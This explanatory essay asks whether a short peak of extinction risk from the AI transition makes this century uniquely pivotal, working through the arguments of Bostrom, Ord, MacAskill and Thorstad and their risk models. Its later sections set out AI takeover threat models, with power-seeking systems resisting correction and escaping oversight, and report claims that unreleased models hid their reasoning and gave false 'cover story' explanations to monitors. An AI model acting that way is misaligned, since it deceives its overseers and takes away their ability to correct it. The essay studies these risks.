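# Does a short peak of extinction risk from AI make this century uniquely pivotal?

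## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Some philosophers and forecasters hold that the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence will expose humanity to a short peak of extinction risk, and that efforts to get through it matter more than similar efforts at almost any other time. The peak would come during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and then far exceed humans at almost all tasks, and the world adjusts to them. The transition might end in catastrophe, or it might end with aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than any human and pursues goals people would endorse. Such an AI might then protect humanity for good. If this picture is right, this century is a hinge of history, a time when people can affect the long-run future far more than people at other times can.

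Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The AI transition brings a high risk of extinction within a short window.
2. People alive now can reduce that risk.
3. The window ends either in permanent catastrophe or in lasting safety.
4. The future that survival would make possible is very valuable.
5. So reducing the risk now does far more good than similar work at other times.

In premise 1, extinction risk is the probability that humanity and any successors it would endorse die out in a given period. The premise requires this risk to be high and concentrated in a short period, and the concentration comes from the expected speed of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, illustrates this speed with a thought experiment in which the last century's advances, from quantum theory and penicillin to the atomic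 bomb, happen within a decade. A society in that position would have about a tenth of the usual time to respond to each new danger.

Premise 2 needs a measure of success. A project that cuts a risk from 20% to 18% reduces it by a tenth in relative terms and by two percentage points in absolute terms. The difference matters when the starting risk changes, since cutting a 1% risk by a tenth reduces it by only 0.1 percentage points.

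The philosopher Nick Bostrom supports premise 4 with a simple calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. About 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length would then be possible. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. Bostrom regards the figure as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Not every moral theory shares these assumptions. The calculation also counts only possible lives, and whether humanity would last long enough for them to be lived depends on premise 3.

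### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Writers on this subject often speak of existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. A global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave another example, a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people live as foragers forever.

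Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It may reach maturity in a way that is permanently flawed. Or it may reach maturity without such flaws but ruin its prospects afterwards.

AI makes the boundary between these classes awkward. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens* in particular, so a world in which machines killed every human and built their own civilisation would not strictly count as extinction. It could still be a flawed realisation, for example if the machines had no conscious experience. It is more natural to say that humanity has died out in such a world, and a definition that includes only the successors humanity would endorse gives that result.

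### From nuclear weapons to superintelligence

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave this kind of dangerous period its best-known name, the "time of perils". In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined a sequence that might occur on many planets. Intelligent life evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and very soon builds devices that can alter a whole world. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through" this period, while others perish.

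Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, had written something similar a decade earlier. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he remarked that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present "the hinge of history". He thought that if our descendants survived the dangerous period, they could spread through the galaxy. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. MacAskill did find one argument in a talk Parfit gave in 2015. Parfit argued there that asteroids and other dangers threaten a species confined to one planet, and that the period will be less critical once people have spread beyond it.

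None of these passages mentions AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made it central to the argument. In the preface, Bostrom called superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether humanity succeeds or fails. In MacAskill's reconstruction, the reasoning starts with an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it could surpass all of humanity combined. The first such system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop it. Its goals, or people's preferences if they had managed to align it, would then determine how all the accessible resources of the universe are used.

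In his 2013 paper, Bostrom had already argued that ruin is unlikely after a well-managed arrival at technological maturity, and perhaps extremely unlikely if humanity gets the setup right. He reasoned that colonies on many worlds would survive a disaster on any one of them, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers would see trouble coming. However, if humanity reaches maturity already split into factions that are bound to fall into war or wasteful competition, Bostrom classifies the outcome as flawed realisation, not later ruin. A low probability of later ruin, in his sense, is therefore compatible with a substantial chance that things go wrong after superintelligence arrives.

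Ord (2020) takes a still broader view in *The Precipice*. He opens the first chapter with Sagan's passage and dates the dangerous era from nuclear weapons, with engineered pandemics and unaligned AI among the larger risks to come. He attributes the danger to a widening gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, because power has grown enormously while wisdom has barely grown. He calls the situation unsustainable and argues that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or probably lose its potential forever. Speaking to Fitch, he compared the era to a walk along a narrow ledge and said he believed it was the most dangerous period humanity will ever face.

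Ord is right that a species cannot run a very high risk of extinction for very long, because it either lowers the risk or eventually dies out. But we can't infer from this how likely it is to lower the risk in time, and these writers disagree about how it could. Sagan looked to prudent limits on technology and Parfit to settlement in space. Ord looks to new institutions and a more mature civilisation. In Bostrom's version, the technology that creates the danger can also end it, a much stranger idea that gives the AI argument its distinctive form.

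### Two worldviews in one argument

MacAskill distinguishes two worldviews that could lead someone to think the present is uniquely important. On the Time of Perils view, people live in a period of unusually high extinction risk, which began with nuclear weapons and will end within a few centuries, once humanity becomes wise enough to handle its technology or spreads to other planets. On the Value Lock-In view, people are close to inventing a technology that will let whoever is alive then preserve their values indefinitely and so control the broad course of the future. He names greater-than-human AI as the most prominent candidate for this technology and associates the view with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

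Either view can be true without the other. Engineered pandemics could make a century very dangerous without settling the long-term future, since survivors would face the same threat in the next century. A single government with obedient AI could lock in its values without much risk of extinction. The AI argument joins the two views because the arrival of superintelligence both creates the danger and determines what follows. An unaligned superintelligence would kill or permanently displace humanity, while an aligned one would remain and guard against later threats.

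Joining them repairs a weakness in the older story. Sagan's survivors have to go on being prudent, century after century, with dangerous technology all around them. An aligned superintelligence able to keep its goals would supply that prudence permanently. The repair has a price, because premise 3 now depends on a claim about AI that the Time of Perils view never needed, namely that the outcome of the transition will last. Someone who finds the danger from AI entirely convincing could still reject that claim. (MacAskill himself doubts that the present is among the most influential times, judged by how much expected good a unit of resources can do.)

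### Why the danger has to be unusual

MacAskill stresses that the Time of Perils view requires extinction risk to be *unusually* high today. If the risk will be even higher in the future, that later time may matter more than the present. If it is high now and stays high indefinitely, humanity's expected future is short, and the argument that preventing extinction is enormously valuable no longer holds. He also requires that people be able to do something about the danger, which corresponds to premise 2, because otherwise knowing about it would not help anyone decide what to do.

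A "high" risk can mean a high risk per century or a high cumulative risk. Risk per century is the chance of catastrophe within one century, given that humanity has reached it. Cumulative risk is the chance that catastrophe has struck by the end of a longer period. If a risk of 20% per century continues for ten centuries, the chance of surviving them all is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, so the cumulative risk is about 89%. If the first century has the same 20% risk but each of the other nine has only 0.1%, the cumulative risk is about 21%, nearly all of it from the first century. People living in the first century could not tell the two cases apart from the danger they faced, because it is the same in both. The peak risk, *r*, is the probability of catastrophe in each century of the dangerous period, and the later risk, *r<sub>l</sub>*, is the probability in each century after that period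 ends. In the second case, *r* is 20% and *r<sub>l</sub>* is 0.1%.

In Bostrom's calculation, the value of reducing risk depends heavily on which case is real. With a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity should expect to last about 100 centuries, because an event with a 1-in-100 chance each century takes 100 centuries to occur on average. A billion people in each of those centuries makes 10<sup>11</sup> lives, one hundred-thousandth of the 10<sup>16</sup> that Earth has room for. Cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves about 1,000 lives in expectation, compared with a hundred million if all 10<sup>16</sup> lives would otherwise follow. A 1% risk is also low compared with the estimates of 10–20% for the present century that Bostrom described in 2013 as fairly typical among people who had examined the question. Formal models make the dependence exact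 by tracking the value of survival century by century.

The argument therefore needs a strong form of the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. EA Forum's *Time of perils*, a reference entry on a website for the effective altruism movement, defines the hypothesis only as the view that humanity is living through a period of unusually high risk. That weaker claim leaves open how far the risk later falls. It would be true even if the risk fell only from 20% per century to 2%, and humanity could then expect to survive only about fifty more centuries.

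### Transition risk and state risk

A further distinction, between transition risks and state risks, explains why people expect AI risk in particular to fall. A transition risk (sometimes called a "step risk") is a danger that humanity faces once, while going through a change. The standard example is the creation of the first superintelligence. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to *Superintelligence*, but notes that some mentions of it predate the book.

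In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) illustrates the contrast with a medical analogy. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of death each day, which accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk, but only during the operation, and a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs "accumulated background ('state') risk against one-off superintelligence ('transition') risk". In that model, the best time to build superintelligence is when the proportional rate at which safety improves equals the background hazard. Bostrom's paper is about the interests of people already alive, so unlike premise 4 it does not rely on the value of a vast future, but the risk has the same structure.

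*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to humanity's total risk over time. Cumulative risk rises slowly until superintelligence arrives, then jumps. After that it probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the superintelligence can prevent any future catastrophe. Delaying superintelligence may give people time to make the jump smaller, but state risk keeps accumulating in the meantime, and humanity may face dangerous transitions in other technologies.

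The relative size of the two kinds of risk is disputed. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars and see no civilisation that has spread among them, so some step between a new star and such a civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, an AI takeover is unlikely to be it, because an AI that went on to colonise space would be as visible as its makers would have been. Dangers that come before AI would then deserve more of the concern. The objection is much weaker if the hard step is behind us, for instance at the origin of life, and nobody knows how hard that was.

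Calling AI a transition risk also assumes much of what premise 3 is supposed to establish. The development of nuclear weapons was a transition too, and humanity got through it in 1945, but the weapons and the danger remained. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American warships. As Ord recounts, their consent would have been enough on any of the three other submarines in the group, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

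## Why does the argument need risk to fall afterwards?

Superintelligence might create a lasting danger, as nuclear weapons did. A simple model shows how much that would matter. Ord (2014) devised the model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* and found that the value of reducing existential risk was "large, but not overwhelming". Tom Adamczewski, publishing as Sittler (2018), explained it at greater length in *The expected value of the long-term future*. David Thorstad (2022) then extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* and gave the fullest version in *High risk, low reward*.

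### If the risk never changes

The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same probability of catastrophe, *r*. It treats every catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value follows one. A century adds value only if humanity survives to the end of it.

Let *V* be the expected value of the whole future, including this century. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives the century and gains *v*. It then stands exactly where it stood before, with a future worth *V* ahead of it. So:

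*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves every later century as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together make *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth the added chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving:

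*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The project's value doesn't depend on the level of risk. If *r* is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival is worth only 5*v* because another catastrophe will probably come soon. If *r* is 1%, survival is worth 100*v*, but the same relative cut adds only a tenth of a percentage point. The project is worth 0.1*v* in both cases. Sittler quotes Ord as saying that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

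Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only *v*, because humanity gets one safe century and then faces the same odds as before. Thorstad uses this to challenge people who think that reducing existential risk has astronomical value partly because the risk is high. In this model, cutting this century's risk by one trillionth is worth one trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

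A cut in risk can also be measured in percentage points, which may seem better than a relative measure because going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. If *f* is the absolute cut, so that *f* = 0.01 means one percentage point, it adds *f* to the chance of survival. Survival is still worth *v*/*r*, so the cut is worth *fv*/*r*. A tenth of a percentage point is then worth 0.005*v* if the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2%. A higher estimate of the risk therefore makes each point less valuable, and the total still can't exceed *v*, because a cut can't be larger than the risk itself. Sittler prefers the relative measure on the grounds that a percentage point becomes much harder to remove when few remain.

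These results conflict with a common informal calculation, which multiplies the enormous value of humanity reaching its full potential by a small reduction in the chance of losing that potential. Following Ord, Sittler calls this the trivial model. The risk in this model is the total risk of ever failing to reach that potential, but people can easily substitute this century's risk by mistake.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the point to Bostrom's calculation, in which reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. To have even that small a chance (10<sup>-8</sup>) of lasting the full billion years, humanity must face a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 15–20% that many of the same writers estimate for this century. Bostrom's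 arithmetic is correct, but a tiny change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk per century.

Whether risk falls afterwards can change whether a project is worth funding. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. If that risk is 2% per century and Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all sources, the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250, while he estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. A project to reduce AI risk would lose value in the same way if other dangers stayed high.

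### Growing value and lasting cuts

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people may be alive and their lives may be better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. If the *N*th century is worth *N* times as much as the present one (linear growth), a relative cut is worth *fv*/*r*. If it is worth *N*<sup>2</sup> times as much (quadratic growth), the cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*<sup>2</sup>. Cubic growth, with *N*<sup>3</sup>, might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction. The table gives his values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

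| Growth in value | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth raises the value of cutting risk in every column, but by far more where the risk is already low. Under quadratic growth, the same relative cut is worth about 11,000 times as much when the risk is 0.2% per century as when it is 20%. Growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity is very unlikely to reach if the risk stays high. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about 1 in 70,000.

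A project might also reduce risk in later centuries. Ord, as Sittler reports, suggests that lessons from nuclear arms control could transfer to other dangers, and that stable institutions could go on providing protection. In the constant-risk model, removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *N* times *v*. Cutting risk by a fraction *f* in every century, forever, is worth

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

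With *r* at 20%, permanently cutting risk by a tenth lengthens humanity's expected future from 4 centuries to about 4.6, a gain of only 5*v*/9. A permanent cut of 90% lengthens it to 49 centuries, a gain of 45*v*. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk millions of years from now, and it's hard to disagree.

However, under the formula, the value of a permanent cut in risk grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%. Thorstad says he knows of no proposed intervention that could eliminate existential risk for all future time, but people hope for something close to this from an aligned superintelligence. That is why, in the AI argument, alignment can be worth so much more than a treaty or an institution.

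### A dangerous period that ends

In Thorstad's time of perils model, humanity faces *N* dangerous centuries, each with risk *r*. If it survives them, the risk falls to *r<sub>l</sub>* and stays there. By the same reasoning as before, the safe future is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *r<sub>l</sub>*)/*r<sub>l</sub>* to people who reach it. The chance of reaching it is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

A cut in this century's risk again adds *fr* to the chance of surviving the century. Survivors gain whatever value the dangerous period still holds, plus a chance of (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> of getting through its remaining *N* − 1 centuries to safety. Multiplying out gives the value of the cut:

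*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*S*

The first term is the gain within the dangerous period. It is always less than *fv*, so any astronomical value must come from the second term, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor". The second term is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The next table gives his results for a peak risk of 20% per century, with the first century's risk cut by a tenth.

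| Later risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, making the later risk a hundred times lower makes a cut in this century's risk a hundred times more valuable. If it lasts fifty centuries, lowering the later risk makes almost no difference to that value, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the safe period begins. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. One is in danger only for a weekend, and has good reason to spend a great deal on staying alive. The other is in danger for a year, has almost no hope of surviving, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

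Sittler did an earlier version of the same calculation. If the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and then falls to 0.1%, removing all of this century's risk adds about 39 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the danger lasted only one century, it would add 100 centuries.

A short period of danger also weakens Thorstad's general lesson that a high estimate of risk undermines the case for reducing it. The crucial factor contains *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>, which rises with *r* until *r* reaches 1/*N*. If the danger lasts five centuries, a relative cut becomes more valuable as the peak risk rises to 20% and less valuable above that. If the danger lasts only one century, a higher peak always makes a relative cut more valuable.

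### One dangerous century

The AI argument has this last form. It treats the transition as a single dangerous century, so *N* = 1. (Thorstad does not give this special case; the working here starts from his formula.) The gain within the dangerous period becomes *fvr* and the gain after it becomes *frS*. Since *v* + *S* = *v*/*r<sub>l</sub>*, the total is:

*fv* × *r*/*r<sub>l</sub>*

Suppose the AI transition carries a 10% risk of extinction and a project cuts it to 9%. The project adds one percentage point to the chance of surviving the transition in every row below, and only the later risk changes.

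| Later risk per century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 1*v* |
| 0.1% | 10*v* |
| One in a million | 10,000*v* |

In the top row the risk never falls, so the formula gives *fv*, the same value as under constant risk. In the bottom row the project is worth ten thousand centuries like this one.

The ratio *r*/*r<sub>l</sub>* also shows how this century compares with later ones. After the transition, humanity is in the constant-risk model with risk *r<sub>l</sub>*, so cutting a later century's risk by the same fraction is worth *fv*. The same relative cut is therefore worth *r*/*r<sub>l</sub>* times as much in the century of the AI transition. With a 10% peak and a later risk of 0.1%, it is worth a hundred times as much. If the later risk is also 10%, it is worth no more than in any later century. Premise 5, that work on extinction risk does far more good now than at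 other times, depends on this ratio being large.

An absolute cut of one percentage point in the transition risk is worth 0.01*v*/*r<sub>l</sub>*, whatever the height of the peak. The same cut in a later century's risk would be worth just as much, but it is impossible if the later risk is only 0.1%. The AI century then matters more because it has more risk to remove.

This doesn't depend on the transition lasting exactly a hundred years. If the danger is over in a decade, *r* is the total risk over that decade, together with any other risk in the same century. But later risk is easy to underestimate when it is stated per year. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Arvo Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model with years as its unit. In one example, the risk is 20% over the next hundred years and then falls to 0.01% per year. That annual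 risk comes to about 1% per century, so the ratio of this century's risk to a later century's is only 20. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth about 29 years of a world like ours.

### Would the later risk stay constant?

Several critics think these results look so discouraging because of the constant rate, not the high peak. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online forum post criticizing Thorstad, starts with the 0.1% annual chance of extinction assumed in the *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. The critic finds the first figure plausible and the second far too low.

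The critic explains this in part by saying that AI is a transition risk, which people should not count again every century. Superintelligence may also be impossible to build, and that would be a fixed fact about the world, not a new risk each year. These are good objections to using the constant-risk model for AI, but they don't apply to the time of perils model, which allows for a danger that humanity meets only once. That model still assumes that *r<sub>l</sub>* stays the same forever, which is harder to defend.

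A constant risk above zero, however small, gives extinction a probability of 1 in the long run. The same is true in the declining-risk scenario in Muñoz Morán's report, where risk falls towards a minimum above zero. He proves that the expected value of the future is then finite, provided that value does not grow exponentially without limit. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of his report, objects to the minimum. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year leaves a chance of about 10<sup>-43</sup> of surviving a million years. A civilisation that had lasted two million years would have the same negligible chance of lasting a third million, which is hard to believe. In reply, Muñoz Morán agrees that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras, but he has no strong view on whether it will fall or rise.

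If the risk keeps falling quickly enough, humanity has a real chance of surviving forever. For example, if the risk is 10% this century and halves in every century after that, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 81%. By contrast, if the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the chance of lasting even a million years is about 1 in 25,000.

A decline that is too slow does not have this effect. One commenter considers a risk that is constant but unknown, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is 1/2. Surviving each century is some evidence that the true risk is low, so the chance falls to 1/3 in the second century, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is 1/(*n* + 1). This still shrinks to zero, but so slowly that humanity would have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting a million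 years, and its expected number of future centuries would be infinite. The assumption that all values are equally likely only simplifies the arithmetic, but the example shows that uncertainty about the later risk can matter more than the best single estimate of it.

For Sittler, whether to assume constant or falling risk depends on where the danger comes from. If a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, produce most of the risk, surviving a thousand centuries would be compelling evidence that people had brought those causes under control, so the estimated risk should fall over time. But if humanity never stops inventing powerful technologies, each one may bring a danger that we can't judge well from past survival. Even a one-in-a-million risk per century from this source would leave only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for a billion years.

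Later dangers seriously weaken the argument only if they keep recurring. Muñoz Morán models a future with a second dangerous century some time after the first. In his default settings, this lowers the value of reducing today's risk by only about a fifth. If humanity has a good chance of surviving the second danger too, most of the expected value of the long future remains.

Thorstad accepts that risk might decline forever. In reply to critics, he has said that the decline would have to be fast and sustained, and that people who expect it should explain what would cause it. He adds that if risk fell to a low level but flared up every so often, the future would be worth much less. He doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or space settlement would reduce risk far enough or soon enough. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he acknowledges the argument that AI could end the dangerous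 period, but sets it aside as too difficult to address in one paper. His models therefore show what an aligned superintelligence would have to achieve, but not whether it could do so.

### Could a far better future make up for continuing danger?

The other doubtful assumption is that every century has the same value. Some critics argue that a civilisation using even a modest share of the Sun's energy could support a billion times as much value per century as ours does.

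Suppose that the AI transition leads straight to such a world. If each later century is worth *k* times the present one, the same reasoning as before gives the value of cutting the transition risk:

*frv*[1 + *k*(1 − *r<sub>l</sub>*)/*r<sub>l</sub>*]

If *k* is a billion and the risk stays at 10% per century forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 90 million centuries like ours. With constant value, it was worth a tenth of one. So an enormous jump in value can make survival astronomically important even if the world stays dangerous.

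This differs sharply from the growth table because the growth happens earlier. In Thorstad's linear, quadratic and cubic models, value starts at today's level and builds up over many centuries, and at a 20% risk humanity usually dies out before value has grown much. Rapid growth driven by AI would bring the gains at the beginning, before the risk had much time to accumulate. Muñoz Morán's own time of perils model is similarly sensitive to how value grows. In that model, a project that achieves a 0.01% relative reduction in risk for five years is worth about three days of present-day value if value is constant, and more than 50,000 years if value grows cubically.

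Thorstad gives several reasons for caution about growth. Exponential growth can't continue indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, income per person would rise from today's average of about $12,000 to more than 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries. Cubic growth requires settlers to keep setting out in every direction for many centuries, and it has to begin soon to make much difference to the value of reducing risk now. In *Three mistakes*, he also cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates stay below replacement and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born.

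Thorstad also examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which people start to settle the stars after a thousand years, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, a million dollars spent on making humanity more likely to survive those thousand years does more good than a million spent on present-day health if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumes that each colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends settlers to the next star, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%. Settling the galaxy slowly therefore doesn't remove the need for low risk.

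These replies are strong against gradual growth in a human population but weaker against the AI argument's scenario, in which machines could do most of the work of expansion and many future inhabitants might be digital minds. We could learn little about such a population from birth rates. Thorstad leaves digital lives out of his demographic discussion, partly because it is unclear whether they are possible or how valuable they would be. Someone who accepts a large jump in value therefore has a reasonable reply to the claim that reducing risk is worth little while danger remains high.

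But the jump does not make the present century special. In the example with a billionfold increase and a constant 10% risk, people living in the next century could also cut their own risk by a tenth. That would be worth about 100 million centuries like ours, slightly more than the 90 million from the same cut now. The increase in value raises both figures. For a cut now to be worth a hundred times as much as the same relative cut later, the later risk still has to be about a hundredth of the peak.

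## How much extinction risk does the AI transition carry, and how concentrated is it?

So far we have assumed a value for the peak risk, *r*. Nobody can measure it from past cases, because no civilisation we know of has been through an AI transition. Estimates rely on arguments about how a catastrophe could happen and on the judgment of people who have studied those arguments. Published figures for this century range from less than half a percent to 25%, partly because they refer to different outcomes.

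### How a takeover could happen

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the most widely used version of the argument in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business and hacking, and that make plans based on an understanding of how power would help them. Carlsmith breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) raises the doubts in the last column.

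| Step | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Costs or technical obstacles may be too great |
| People have strong incentives to deploy them | 80% | Governments may restrict or monopolise them |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive | 40% | Language models already interpret vague instructions sensibly |
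| Some deployed systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% | Laws or strong norms may keep risky systems out of use |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | They may resemble a powerful state that never outcompetes the others |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The result may be milder than people fear |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

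The third step contains the central technical claim. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that passes a test, and a system can learn to pass the test without acquiring the goal the developers intended. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to seek power and resist correction.

In 2023, Bernard saw little evidence of power-seeking in public models. Reports from inside the leading companies are now more worrying. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false "cover story" explanations to satisfy human monitors. These accounts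 are mostly anonymous and don't show how often this happens, and deceiving a monitor is much less serious than seizing power. But they make the third and fourth steps harder to dismiss.

Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe". A decision not to release a model would therefore not necessarily break Carlsmith's chain.

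If recent progress makes the first two steps nearly certain, and the other probabilities stay at Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, the total rises from 5% to about 10%. Further AI progress can't raise it much through those two steps. The remaining disagreement is about how AI systems will behave and whether people could stop them.

### Ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could avoid destruction. They find four main ways:

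- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the total risk is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%.

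Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. This is less clear under their own method, since a 68% chance that each barrier holds would bring the total risk down to about 1%, and 68% does not sound extreme. But the optimist's case is weaker if the barriers can fail together, as they can here. A system clever and hostile enough to defeat attempts at alignment will probably be good at defeating oversight too, so the chance that this last barrier holds should be set lower than if it were considered alone.

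Their framework does require people who find every story of AI takeover speculative to explain how humanity would survive. They usually have some story of survival in mind, and it may be equally speculative. A lasting ban, for example, would need the agreement of governments and companies that each gain by continuing development. And if AI systems turned out to be harmless because they had no interest in human affairs, companies would go back to developing systems they could use.

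However, their totals cover a few thousand years, so they are not estimates of *r*. Much of the pessimism about oversight comes from small risks that accumulate as new generations of AI appear. Someone could accept a high total on these grounds and still reject the idea of a short peak.

### What the published figures measure

Cappelen and colleagues also distinguish four outcomes that people often combine: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and a loss of political control that leaves much personal freedom intact. They count the first three as failures to survive. Other estimates count different sets of outcomes. Whether a takeover that leaves people alive would settle the long-run future is a separate question.

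In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all sources. The AI figure includes permanent disempowerment, so Ord's estimate of extinction alone would have been lower. The AI figure is also a judgment from 2020, before today's systems existed.

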